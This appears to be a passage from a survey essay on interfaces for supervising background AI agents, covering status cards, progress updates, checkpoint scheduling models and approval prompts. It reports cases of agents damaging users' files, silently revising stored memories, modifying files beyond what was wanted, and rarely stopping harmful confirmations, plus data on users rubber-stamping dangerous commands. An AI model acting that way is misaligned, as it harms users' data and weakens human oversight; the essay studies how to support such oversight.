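Delegating, adjusting and checking all depend on a record that the software keeps for each task, even when its window is closed. Jin and colleagues write this record as T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩, where G is the goal, C the constraints, S the observable state, A the available actions, and H the history. For the desktop, the goal might be to sort everything by content and the constraint to stay inside one folder. The state would be 112 items moved, the actions would include pausing and undoing, and the history would list every move. Users can change G and C when they delegate,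 trigger an action in A when they adjust, and read S when they check. The agent updates S and H as it works.

Separating these fields lets the software update one part of the display without changing the rest. If someone listening to background music asks for instrumental jazz, the agent has to choose new tracks but can leave the volume slider where it was. A control also should not change its meaning without some sign. If "undo" applied to the owner's photographs when she left but applies to her tax papers when she returns, the interface must show the change. Few proposals mention the case where the agent cannot establish the current state, but the interface should show that uncertainty too.

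Orvlet, a desktop research prototype, shows each task as a small pill-shaped label at the edge of the screen, with the task's status and main control. The label fades to half-transparent after three seconds without activity, and moving the pointer over it opens a card. If the agent has a question, it appears at the edge of the screen and stays until the user reads or dismisses it, but it doesn't take over the keyboard while she is typing.

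The demonstrations are playing music, showing two time zones and a countdown, looking up how many stars a software project has, and comparing two share prices. In tasks like these, the user can immediately see or hear whether the result is right, and a mistake does almost no harm. Sorting 189 items is much harder to summarize on a label. Jin and colleagues recognize that a compact display can hide rare but necessary decisions, and that several agents may each make a reasonable request at the same moment. Grouping the requests would reduce interruptions but could delay an urgent request.

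The record also has no separate field for assumptions. The rule that "scan" means a photograph is neither part of the owner's goal nor a constraint she set, so it would appear only indirectly, in a history of 40 moves. Bansal and colleagues describe a partial model for such a field in ChatGPT's list of remembered facts about a user, which the user can read and edit.

### A control surface to return to

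In *The Receding User*, based on a video essay by Saleh, Dubowsky proposes giving the agent much more of the screen. A persistent surface would have panels for the current state, a timeline, deviations from what the user expected, and ways to intervene. The chat box would be one of several panels.

He takes a different lesson from each of the older systems he admires. Air traffic controllers read the whole airspace at a glance and step in for exceptions, so a display should prioritize the present state over a narration of events. In process control, operators can face alarm flooding, when so many alarms go off that they cannot act on any of them, so their displays should emphasize trends and deviations. Unix has separate tools for separate questions. One command lists the running programs and another prints new lines of a log as they arrive, so an administrator can check what is running without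 reading through past events.

Dubowsky also draws on Bret Victor's 2006 essay *Magic Ink*, which argued that designers treat most software as something to manipulate, although people mainly want to read it. A user who was away while the agent was working has a lot to read when she gets back, and a chat transcript presents it poorly.

The panel for deviations is the most useful part of the proposal and the hardest to build. A plant's engineers decide in advance what temperature a tank should have, so software can easily detect a departure. The desktop's owner wrote only one or two sentences, which gives software little to compare the agent's actions with. The agent could fill this gap by stating a plan before it starts, such as "move 189 items into five folders, delete nothing". Any deletion or move to a sixth folder would then count as a deviation. The panel would still not flag the 40 misfiled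 letters, because the agent had planned to move them to Photos.

Downs, in *How might AI agents make work visible?*, comes closer to showing what a plan means. The designs for British government services draw on sessions at the charity Citizens Advice, where advisers printed plans and laid them on the table so people could point to and question them. Downs proposes dividing an agent's work into tasks, such as renewing a document or booking an appointment. A user can open each task to read what it requires, its consequences, and why the agent included it. A board shows which tasks are in progress, waiting or done. The agent could also point out what has not happened, such as a missing survey when someone is moving house.

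None of these four works reports a test with users. Orvlet does run, so building such a tool is possible. But all four leave open whether someone who comes back to an Orvlet card or a cockpit understands her situation faster or catches more mistakes.

### What current products show

Companies have settled on fairly similar displays. The table compares those of an operating system, a coding agent and an always-on assistant, using what their makers have published or said.

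| | Microsoft: Windows taskbar | Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*: Claude Code | Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*: Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a run | Completed steps and the current step, or a preview of an image | One row per session with its name, current activity and age | A subtle indicator at the top of the phone screen |
| When blocked | A question with buttons or a text box | A yellow icon, the question, and how long the agent has waited | A message in the same place |
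| On completion | A text summary or links to the files produced | A green icon and a one-line result | Results in the same place |
| Named states | Running, completed, needs attention, paused, error | Working, needs input, idle, completed, failed, stopped | None published |

All three are recent, and Microsoft marks its interface as experimental. Windows Latest (2026) reported that in April the company sent taskbar agents, with support for agents from other companies, to its Release Preview test channel. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 brings AI agents integration to the Taskbar*, a green tick on the icon means the agent has finished and a yellow alert means it needs input. Agent view, the screen that lists background sessions in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a research preview.

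Google previewed Halo in May 2026, with release planned for later that year, but gave few details. Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, told Android Authority that background agents will need to ask questions, give updates and show results, and that Halo gives them a place to do so. The audience for such a display is growing. *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reports that Google began combining Spark with the main Gemini chat in October. A month later, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that people can now have an agent shop and call businesses for them for free.

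Windows makes the most useful distinction, between a "paused" task, which can resume without the user, and one that "needs attention", which cannot. The user can therefore tell whether she has to act. Claude Code has finer categories for how a run ended, but it groups finished, failed and stopped sessions under the heading Completed. Failed sessions have a red icon, but someone who reads only the heading could mistake a failure for a success.

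Neither Windows nor Claude Code has a label for an unknown state. Claude Code comes closer, because the shape of each icon, separately from its colour, shows whether the underlying program is still running. But if the computer goes to sleep while a session is responding, the session can be unresponsive after the computer wakes. Claude Code restarts the session when the user opens it, but none of the six labels describes its condition before then.

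Much of what the user reads is also reported by the agent itself. Windows displays the state that an app reports. In agent view, a small language model writes the one-line summaries, and between summaries the row shows the session's own recent output, updated at most every 15 seconds. The label for a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, is an exception because it uses evidence from outside the agent. Its number turns green when automated checks have passed and no review is blocking the change. Anthropic advises users to look there for the result when a task ends in a pull request. A green icon for "completed" means only that the session ended without an error, so the user still has to check whether it did what she wanted.

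In agent view, a user can select a row and answer an agent's question without opening the whole conversation. According to a newer version of Anthropic's documentation, this doesn't work for permission requests. Her reply waits in a queue while the agent keeps waiting, so she may think she has dealt with the request. But if she types exactly "/stop", the software ends the session at once without passing the word to the agent. The woman whose inbox was disappearing needed a command like this on her phone.

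### Users who chose not to look

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) found that some people don't want to see what an agent did in their absence, although the proposals and products so far assume that they do. The study looked at AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and focused on those that can also wake on a timer, use tools and send messages unprompted. The researchers inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions.

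One participant connected an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters by hand would have been easier, but she wanted it to have letters she would not read. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries. Both knew how the software worked, and they limited what they saw out of respect for what they regarded as a partner's privacy.

However, the woman who chose not to read her companion's private diaries did intervene when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, and she had the post deleted and revised. The letters are a harder case because real people received them, whether or not she had read them.

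Feng and colleagues therefore propose "protective visibility", under which users need not review everything an agent writes. They should always be able to inspect and correct what the agent records about them, including its guesses, its later revisions, and what it actually deletes when asked to forget something. They should also be able to inspect and correct any action that affects the world outside their relationship with the agent, such as a public post, a message to someone else or a purchase.

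The first category matters for office assistants too. The researchers found assistants that revise what they have stored about a person while she is away. An optional job in OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that emptied the inbox, consolidates recent memories into a lasting file without notifying the user. She might later notice that the agent behaves differently and not know why.

They also found that limits that look alike can differ in how strictly they are enforced. In some systems code blocks messages during quiet hours, while in others the model is only instructed not to send them. Users can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit applies, so the researchers recommend labelling behaviour as enforced, instructed or default. One participant learned the difference after her companion modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She then changed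 its access to read-only.

This evidence is narrow. The ten women came from one social media platform, nine described their agents as romantic partners, and the researchers read the projects' code without running it. Many users will avoid looking at a desktop their agent has sorted because they are busy, and hardly any will do so out of respect for the agent. The proposal still suits busy users because it picks out a small set of things that should be on the screen even when the user would rather not look.

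### A status card for the desktop

Suppose the owner comes back while the agent is blocked. A card that combines the better parts of these designs might look like this.

| Line | What she sees |
|---|---|
| State | Blocked: waiting 12 minutes for your answer |
| Decision | Merge the backup folders into Documents? Merge / Keep separate / Show me |
| Changed | 112 of 189 items moved, nothing deleted |
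| Assumed | 40 files with "scan" in the name are photographs. Change this |
| Next | Sort the other 77 items, then rename the photographs by date |
| Limits | Deleting is blocked by the system. The agent has instructions to stay on the desktop |
| Controls | Stop / Undo moves / See every move |

The lines for state and changes help her perceive the situation, the assumption helps her understand it, and the next step helps her predict what will happen. The decision comes near the top because nothing will happen until she makes it. When the agent stops for a decision, the card should show the choice and its alternatives together. How readily the agent should stop is a separate design problem.

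While the agent runs normally, the card can shrink to a dot and a count at the edge of the screen. Most of the 112 moves are unsurprising, so they stay behind a link. The assumption stays visible on the open card because it affects 40 files and the agent is about to act on it again.

The count should come from the file system, since a record independent of the agent will still be right if the agent's own account is wrong. "Stop" should end the program directly, as it does in agent view. If the software loses contact with the agent, the first line should change to something like "Unknown: no contact since 6:42 pm", with the last recorded count underneath. A card that still showed "Running" would be worse than no card, because it would give her a reason not to investigate.

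When the run ends, the card should show "Finished" and leave the owner to judge whether the desktop is well organized. The card should begin with the changes she is least likely to expect, such as any folders the agent merged, and then give the totals for screenshots and photos. Because deletion is blocked, the agent could list the three empty files and four empty folders and offer to remove them.

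The line for assumptions would be the hardest to fill, because an agent can report a choice only if it recognizes that it made one. An agent that never considered that "scan" might mean a letter has nothing to report. The surrounding software could help by looking for patterns in the moves, such as 40 files with the same word in their names that all went to the same folder. It could show her the pattern with two or three example files, without having to determine whether the rule was wrong, and she would recognize her letters.

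## Do progress updates help while the agent is working?

The status card is for an owner who has been away. If she stays near the computer, the agent can also report its progress while it works, which may help her or just distract her. Designers faced a simpler version of this question in the 1980s, when people waited for programs to load files from floppy disks.

### Progress bars and visible effort

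*Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces* (Myers, 1985) summarizes an experiment in which 48 people each tried two versions of a simple transport management program. They rated versions with a progress indicator clearly higher, and 86.1% liked the indicators. Myers thought the indicators helped people estimate when a job would finish and plan around it. The indicators also showed whether the program was still running, because the program had to move the bar itself and the bar stopped if the program crashed. An hourglass looked the same whether or not the program had crashed.

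*Information Technology Progress Indicators* reports that people preferred a steady progress bar to one that stalled, and that the steady bar made the wait seem shorter. They liked the stalling bar better when a message explained the stall. According to *The impact of progress indicators on task completion*, more people gave up on online questionnaires when early feedback showed slow progress. An agent's progress is bound to be uneven, so a sentence explaining a delay may be more useful than a bar.

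Visible effort can also make people value a result more than it deserves. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed its work while they waited over one that gave the same results instantly. This was partly due to reciprocity, as people who thought the site had worked hard for them valued its service more. People could likewise overvalue the work of an agent that lists every folder it opens, even if it files the contracts in the wrong place.

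### An assistant that reports each step

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested step-by-step updates on 45 people from a car company. Each participant sat in a full-size mock-up of a car and read requests aloud to a voice assistant. The assistant took 26 seconds and three steps to find the fastest route to work with a McDonald's on the way. It took 45 seconds and six steps to plan a route to a Mr Bergheim, who had emailed his address, with a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%.

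In the silent version, the assistant made a click, displayed "I am planning" and said nothing more until it began its full answer after 18 or 33 seconds. In the other version, it gave a spoken and written update every five seconds, such as that it had found Mr Bergheim in the contacts, had found his address in an email or was checking the battery. It then finished with a shorter summary. Both versions took the same total time. Each participant tried both versions with both kinds of request while parked and while "driving", starting with either condition. In the driving task, they clicked a mouse to keep a drifting car in its lane on a screen.

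| Measure | Scale | Average change with updates (95% confidence interval) | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1 to 7 | +0.90 to +1.54 | 1.01 |
| User experience | −3 to +3, weighted by what each person considered important | +0.06 to +0.24 | 0.54 |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | +0.01 to +0.60 | 0.38 |
| Task load | 0 to 100 | −8.54 to −0.35 | −0.26 |

The effect size is a version of Cohen's d for experiments in which the same people try both conditions. The researcher subtracts each person's rating of the silent version from their rating of the version with updates, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

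d_z = mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences

A value of 1 means the average change is as large as the typical variation in that change from person to person. If the differences followed a bell curve, a value of 1.01 would mean about 84% of people found the version with updates faster, and a value of 0.38 would mean about 65% trusted it more. With no effect, both percentages would be 50%.

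Researchers often call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warned that these labels are arbitrary. His shortcut for calculating effect size is to divide the t statistic by the square root of the number of people. For perceived speed, this gives 7.67 ÷ √45, or about 1.14 instead of 1.01. It also gives 0.49 for user experience, 0.31 for trust and −0.33 for task load. Kirmayr and colleagues may have divided by a different standard deviation. The effect on speed is by far the largest either way, but with the shortcut the effects on trust and load are about equal in size.

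The updates made the assistant seem faster, although they saved no time. People gave the 45-second request with updates an average speed rating of 4.97, compared with 4.10 for the 26-second request without them. The effect on trust is much less certain because its confidence interval almost reaches zero. With updates, participants rated the assistant as more reliable and more trustworthy, but their reported confidence in it did not clearly change.

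The updates slightly reduced task load, mainly because people were less frustrated. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected task load to rise because the updates gave people more to listen to, but the updates mostly divided up information that the silent version delivered all at once. One participant said that "a complete dump is harder to absorb."

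The updates helped both parked and driving participants, but the simulated driving wasn't demanding enough to significantly raise the load people reported. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether updates help a driver at a busy junction or someone concentrating on other work at a desk.

The experiment also doesn't show why the updates helped, because it had no version in which the assistant just said "working on it" from time to time. The researchers left that version out because earlier studies had already found that such cues make waits feel shorter. They argued that updates need real content, partly because other researchers had found that explaining a delay raises trust more than just announcing it. They may be right, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the content from the reassurance of hearing something. If reassurance accounts for most of the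 effect, a small moving icon might work nearly as well without giving the user anything to read.

### Less detail with experience

In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. They wanted the detail to return when a task was new, ambiguous or risky. They were happy for the assistant to pick a fast-food stop with little comment, but wanted it to check before contacting anyone, because "with emails, a lot can go wrong." They disagreed about updates during music or conversations with passengers, and many asked for a way to mute the updates.

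This pattern is sensible, but the participants had used the assistant for only about an hour, not for weeks, so they were predicting what they would want. Another weakness is that users can judge the agent only by the mistakes they notice. The owner of the desktop might reduce the detail after ten runs that seemed successful, even though the agent had misfiled letters in three of them. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that software could estimate reliability from how often users accept, correct or override the assistant's work, but those figures would also miss errors that users didn't notice.

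The researchers limit their advice to tasks lasting several seconds to a minute. They expect that sustained updates over many minutes would overwhelm people. An agent that spoke every five seconds would produce 720 updates in an hour.

### Too much to read, or too little

Many agent runs keep the user waiting for up to a few minutes. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call these "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily, and asked each to describe two or three recent waits. The length of a wait was hard to predict. One participant said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour."

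Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for mistakes. One had stopped an agent after noticing that it was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace, the running record of the agent's steps and reasoning, too dense to follow, and felt they were wasting their time. When they left, eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, where they often stayed longer than they meant to. Some wanted to plan their next request, but a new chat window had no information about the run in progress.

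Shome and colleagues saw similar trouble among people who had never used an agent before. Manus, one of the two agents they tested, showed a detailed log of every action. Some participants ignored it and judged only the result. Others enjoyed seeing how the agent worked, but couldn't pick out the important steps from paragraphs that all looked alike and went by too quickly. Some disliked the volume ("It's just non-stop spewing"). One participant didn't know whether "clicking element" was jargon or a sign that something was wrong. Another wondered whether the log was slowing the agent down and wanted to switch the log off.

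Operator, the other agent, had the opposite fault. It often froze without an error message, and many participants didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Some kept rewording their requests, while others blamed the website or their own computer's security settings. The interviewer eventually had to step in. A progress indicator of the kind Myers described would at least have stopped moving when the agent froze, which could have alerted participants to the problem.

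Despite the complaints about its log, Manus received the highest usability score in the study, 90.6 out of 100 for making slides. Operator scored 69.2 on the same task, the lowest. Participants loved the slides Manus made, though few would have presented them unedited. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an agent's updates are good.

Shome and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure, which means showing a short summary first and the details on request. They also recommend adapting the display to the task. A live view of the browser would take up more of the screen for an agent that operates websites, while sources would take up more of it for a research agent. They did not test these designs, but Pu and colleagues built and tested a related one.

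### Picking out the decisions

Sidecar, a browser extension by Pu and colleagues, adds a second chat next to the agent's. This chat cannot change the agent's work, so users can ask about the run, try out ideas or draft their next instruction without affecting it. Under the chat, Sidecar lists ideas worth exploring and decisions worth reviewing.

1. When the user sends a prompt, the extension detects the request in the browser's network traffic and starts following the run.
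2. It collects the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning and whatever the agent has produced so far. It can reconstruct code that the agent's page doesn't fully display, and it samples frames from generated videos.
3. Once it has enough evidence, a small, fast language model looks for choices that the agent made and the prompt did not specify.
4. Each choice appears as a short line of text, which the user can open to see the evidence behind it.

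Suppose a user asks an agent for a web tool to organize a potluck dinner. The agent has to decide how many dishes a given number of guests will need, so it invents a formula. The card shows her the formula in the code, and she can have Sidecar draft an instruction to change it.

A card like this could fill in the assumptions line on the desktop owner's status card, since a second model might notice a choice the agent made without realizing it. The second model could also miss that choice or report one the agent never made. Some cards rely on the agent's own reasoning text, so they can't be more accurate than that text.

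Sidecar offers more suggestions as the wait gets longer and the agent produces more work. It offers nothing new while the user is typing to the agent, and it removes outdated suggestions. Pu and colleagues first tried using a language model to predict the length of each wait, but its predictions tended to be too long and were not accurate enough to use.

The researchers then tested Sidecar with 16 people from a large technology company. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Each person worked for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without, and could do whatever they normally did while waiting. They waited 119 times in all, and the median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without.

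Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without it and 7 of 63 with it. The logs missed some distractions, such as when one participant without Sidecar kept the agent on screen but picked up a phone.

| Survey item, rated 1 to 7 | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | Statistically significant? |
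|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away while waiting | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | No |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5 | 6 | No |

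The median for mental demand doubled, whereas the updates in the car had slightly reduced task load. The difference probably comes from what people had to do with the information. Hearing that the assistant has found Mr Bergheim's address only requires listening, but someone who reads that the agent has chosen a formula has to decide whether she likes it, and perhaps what to ask for instead.

Some of this effort was worthwhile. One participant making a restaurant advertisement featuring dogs got suggestions about the dogs' personalities, which were irrelevant but prompted the idea of ending on the restaurant's logo. Other suggestions came too early or too often. A participant who was comfortable thinking one step ahead described getting caught in a loop, because each idea arrived before they had finished with the last. A designer who couldn't code didn't want to review the agent's choice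 of algorithm, but would have liked to know where it got the font.

Keeping people on the agent's tab may keep them from other useful work. Some of the time on other tabs went to shopping and lunch menus, but one participant answered a manager's questions while waiting, and others wanted to review code. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much of this work Sidecar displaced. Many participants also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so a tool meant to help people follow the agent's work may distract them from it.

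It is also unclear which part of Sidecar made the difference. The study compared it with an ordinary agent page, so a plain second chat with access to the run might have kept people there too. Fourteen of the 16 participants typed in the chat at least once, and people opened 45 of the 112 suggestions. Five said novelty was one reason for their interest, so that interest might fade after a week.

### Whether people judged the work better

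None of these experiments measured whether people became better at telling good work from bad, and someone who enjoys the updates and stays at her desk can still accept bad work.

The assistant in the car followed a script, with no errors for people to catch, and carried out the same requests with or without updates. The updates raised trust without making the assistant more reliable. This was an improvement if people had trusted the silent version too little, but it made them overconfident if they had already trusted it enough. To know which happened, we would need to compare people's trust with the assistant's actual reliability.

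Sidecar comes closer, because its decision cards are supposed to reveal choices the user would otherwise miss. Six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. These discoveries came early enough to save some work.

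Yet the survey items about understanding the agent and noticing its choices showed no significant improvement. With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The items also recorded only what people thought they had noticed, and people can't report decisions they were unaware of. Participants' ratings of their own performance did not change significantly either. Pu and colleagues did not check how many of the agent's unstated decisions the cards revealed, or whether the finished videos and web tools contained fewer unwanted choices.

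A direct test would use runs with known mistakes. The agent could wrongly send 40 scanned letters to Photos in half the runs and sort everything correctly in the rest. Some people would see progress updates and others would not. The researchers would count how many people in each group stopped the bad runs and how many stopped the good ones, because updates that made people suspicious of every run would also lead them to stop more bad ones.

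## When should an agent stop and ask?

Progress updates leave the user to notice mistakes herself, whereas at a checkpoint the agent pauses so that she can inspect or approve its work. If the agent sorting her desktop paused before every move, she would have to answer 189 questions. But an agent that paused only at the end could spend an hour building on the mistaken rule that "scan" means a photograph. Designers need something in between, so they have to decide which moments are worth an interruption.

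### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed a rule for this choice and built it into LookOut, a Microsoft program that analyzed each email as the user opened it. LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened her calendar with its best guess filled in, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing. To choose, it compared the expected utility of each option, where p is the probability that she wants the service:

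expected utility = p × (value if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if she does not)

Suppose the desktop agent is unsure whether to merge the backup folders into Documents. These values are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | She wants the merge | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge without asking | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Leave the folders alone | 0.3 | 1 |

Asking never scores 1, because even a useful question takes some of her attention. With these values, the agent should leave the folders alone if p is below 25%, ask if p is between 25% and 89%, and merge them if p is above 89%.

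The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an undo button raises the value of an unwanted merge from 0 to 0.7, the agent should merge without asking once p passes 50%. If there is no undo button but she is concentrating on something else, both values for asking might fall by 0.2. The agent should then ask only when p is between 50% and 67%.

The rule needs a reasonable estimate of p, and an agent that doesn't realize it is making a choice has no estimate. Even asking the agent directly may not help much. *SEAM* (2026) reports an experiment that recreated the exact point at which agents were about to confirm an action, then asked them whether to submit it or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points. Agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the warning sign was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email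 several steps earlier. An agent's doubts are therefore a useful reason to ask the user, but a designer can't rely on them alone.

An uncertain agent can also do less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and let her pick. The desktop agent could similarly sort everything else and leave the backup folders where they are.

The agent can instead look for the answer itself, for instance by opening a few of the "scan" files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a rule for how long to keep looking. The agent should search again if the cost of one more search is less than the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the cost of asking. The cost of asking includes the user's effort and the time spent waiting for a reply, so an agent should search for longer when its user is out for the evening than when she is at her desk.

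### Waiting for a good moment

The timing of an agent's question affects how much it disrupts the user. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, found in an experiment with 50 people that interruptions in the middle of a task were more disruptive than interruptions between tasks. *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* compared interruptions at coarse breaks, between large parts of a task, with interruptions at fine breaks, between small steps. People took longer to resume work after an interruption at a fine break, possibly because they have more to keep in mind at that point.

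*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work. Over five days, 15 professional developers received 229 suggestions from an AI assistant. They engaged with 52% of those that appeared at a boundary in their work, such as just after committing a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, such as after declining an edit.

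The developers could ignore a suggestion without much harm, but an agent that needs an answer may be unable to continue. Its wait can be short, though. Earlier experiments found that shifting an interruption by just a few seconds, to a moment of lower mental effort, made it much less disruptive. The agent could sort screenshots until the owner has sent the email she is writing, then ask about the backup folders.

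### The cost of checking late

If an agent waits for a convenient moment to ask the user, it may already have built on a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when to place checks within a run. They first watched eight people use three agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

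When participants checked at the end, they usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screenshot with what they had expected.
2. **Diagnose.** If it was wrong, they went back to the start and stepped through the run until they found the first error. In one run, the agent's list of actions said it had clicked July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent what to change.
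4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from the error onwards.

The model looks for the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

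The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, since any of them could contain the first error.

- C is the time she needs to confirm the result at step j.
- D is the time she needs to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- F is the time she needs to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent needs to redo the steps from m to j.
- V(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end, if the later checkpoints are in the best places.

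P(no error) is the product of the reliabilities of all the steps since the last check. If there is no error, the user has spent C and the run continues from j. If there is one, she also has to diagnose it, correct it and redo work, and she can trust only the work before the error. The algorithm starts at the end of the run and works backwards. It can ignore F when placing checkpoints, because someone has to explain each correction wherever the checks are.

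The model is based on three assumptions: that a result is clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well and so reviews it from the beginning, and that an uncorrected error spoils later work. Zhou and colleagues saw exceptions to all three. A slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links was not clearly a mistake. One participant who knew the cooking game Overcooked well skipped straight to the serving stage to find an error. Other participants preferred to fix a small fault in the finished file themselves.

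### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played Overcooked, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant used both kinds of checking on all three tasks.

With intermediate checks, the average time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. In the survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

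The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the agent went wrong. They cut total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors.

The saving applies mainly to runs that go wrong, because six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. The researchers set the simulated agents' reliability at 87.5% to 93% per step, based on agents they had tried in 2025, and those figures are now out of date. With a more reliable agent, most runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only add time.

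The model also doesn't count the time someone needs to get back to other work after a check, although Zhou and colleagues saw participants turn to other tasks while the agent ran. An owner who is cooking dinner, for example, might well resent having to stop for a checkpoint.

### Checking a run of 30 steps

Small differences in the reliability of each step matter a great deal over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 45% of 30-step runs will contain an error (1 − 0.98³⁰). At 99.9% reliability, about 3% will.

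A simplified version of the model shows how this changes the best number of checks. Suppose each check takes the user 20 seconds, and that inspecting a step or redoing it takes 10 seconds. Suppose too that the agent makes no second mistake after a correction. If there are n steps between checks, an error at step m means she inspects m steps and the agent redoes n − m + 1. Together that is always n + 1 steps, so the expected time spent on checking and repair is:

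number of checks × [20 + P(error between checks) × (n + 1) × 10] seconds

| Checks | Steps between checks | Expected time at 98% reliability | Expected time at 99.9% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 161 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 120 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 30 | 1 | 612 seconds | 601 seconds |

Three checks are best at 98% because they limit how much work an error can spoil, while a single check at the end is best at 99.9%. Thirty checks are a poor choice in both cases because the user spends about ten minutes confirming steps that are nearly all correct.

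When errors are rare, the best spacing is roughly:

n ≈ √(time per check ÷ (error rate per step × time to inspect or redo a step))

At 98% reliability this gives √(20 ÷ 0.2), or 10 steps. At 99.9% it gives about 45 steps, which is longer than the run. Because of the square root, cutting an agent's errors to a quarter only doubles how long its user should wait between checks.

Real errors are spread less evenly. An agent that misunderstands the request goes wrong at step 1, which is a good reason to review its plan before it starts. If the plan for the desktop included the rule "treat files with 'scan' in the name as photographs", the owner could correct it before the agent moved anything.

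The model also measures only time, so it treats a permanent deletion like any other step. Suppose step 12 permanently deletes files that the agent considers duplicates. At 99.9% reliability, there is about a 1.2% chance that the agent has gone wrong by then, including in its choice of what to delete. The schedule that takes the least time still has only one check, which comes 18 steps too late. If the user would spot the error, a 20-second check just before the deletion is worthwhile whenever losing the files would be worse for her than losing about 28 minutes, and losing fifteen years of family photographs would be far worse. Zhou and colleagues recognized this limitation and recommended compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

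### Why people stop reading approval requests

That calculation assumes she reads the question. Most current products ask through an approval prompt, which shows a proposed action and lets the user allow or refuse it. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file write and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

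According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts asking permission to run a command. Most of these commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so this doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

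The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result fits what people say about their own habits. If the desktop's owner caught only 13.6% of bad deletions, the 20-second check would be worthwhile only for losses of nearly three and a half hours or more. Her photographs would still justify the check, but it would usually fail to save them.

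Users may approve a dangerous action because, after dozens of harmless prompts in a row, reading the next one seems like a waste of time, and the dangerous one looks much the same. Many prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompts were uninformative because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves everything inside that script.

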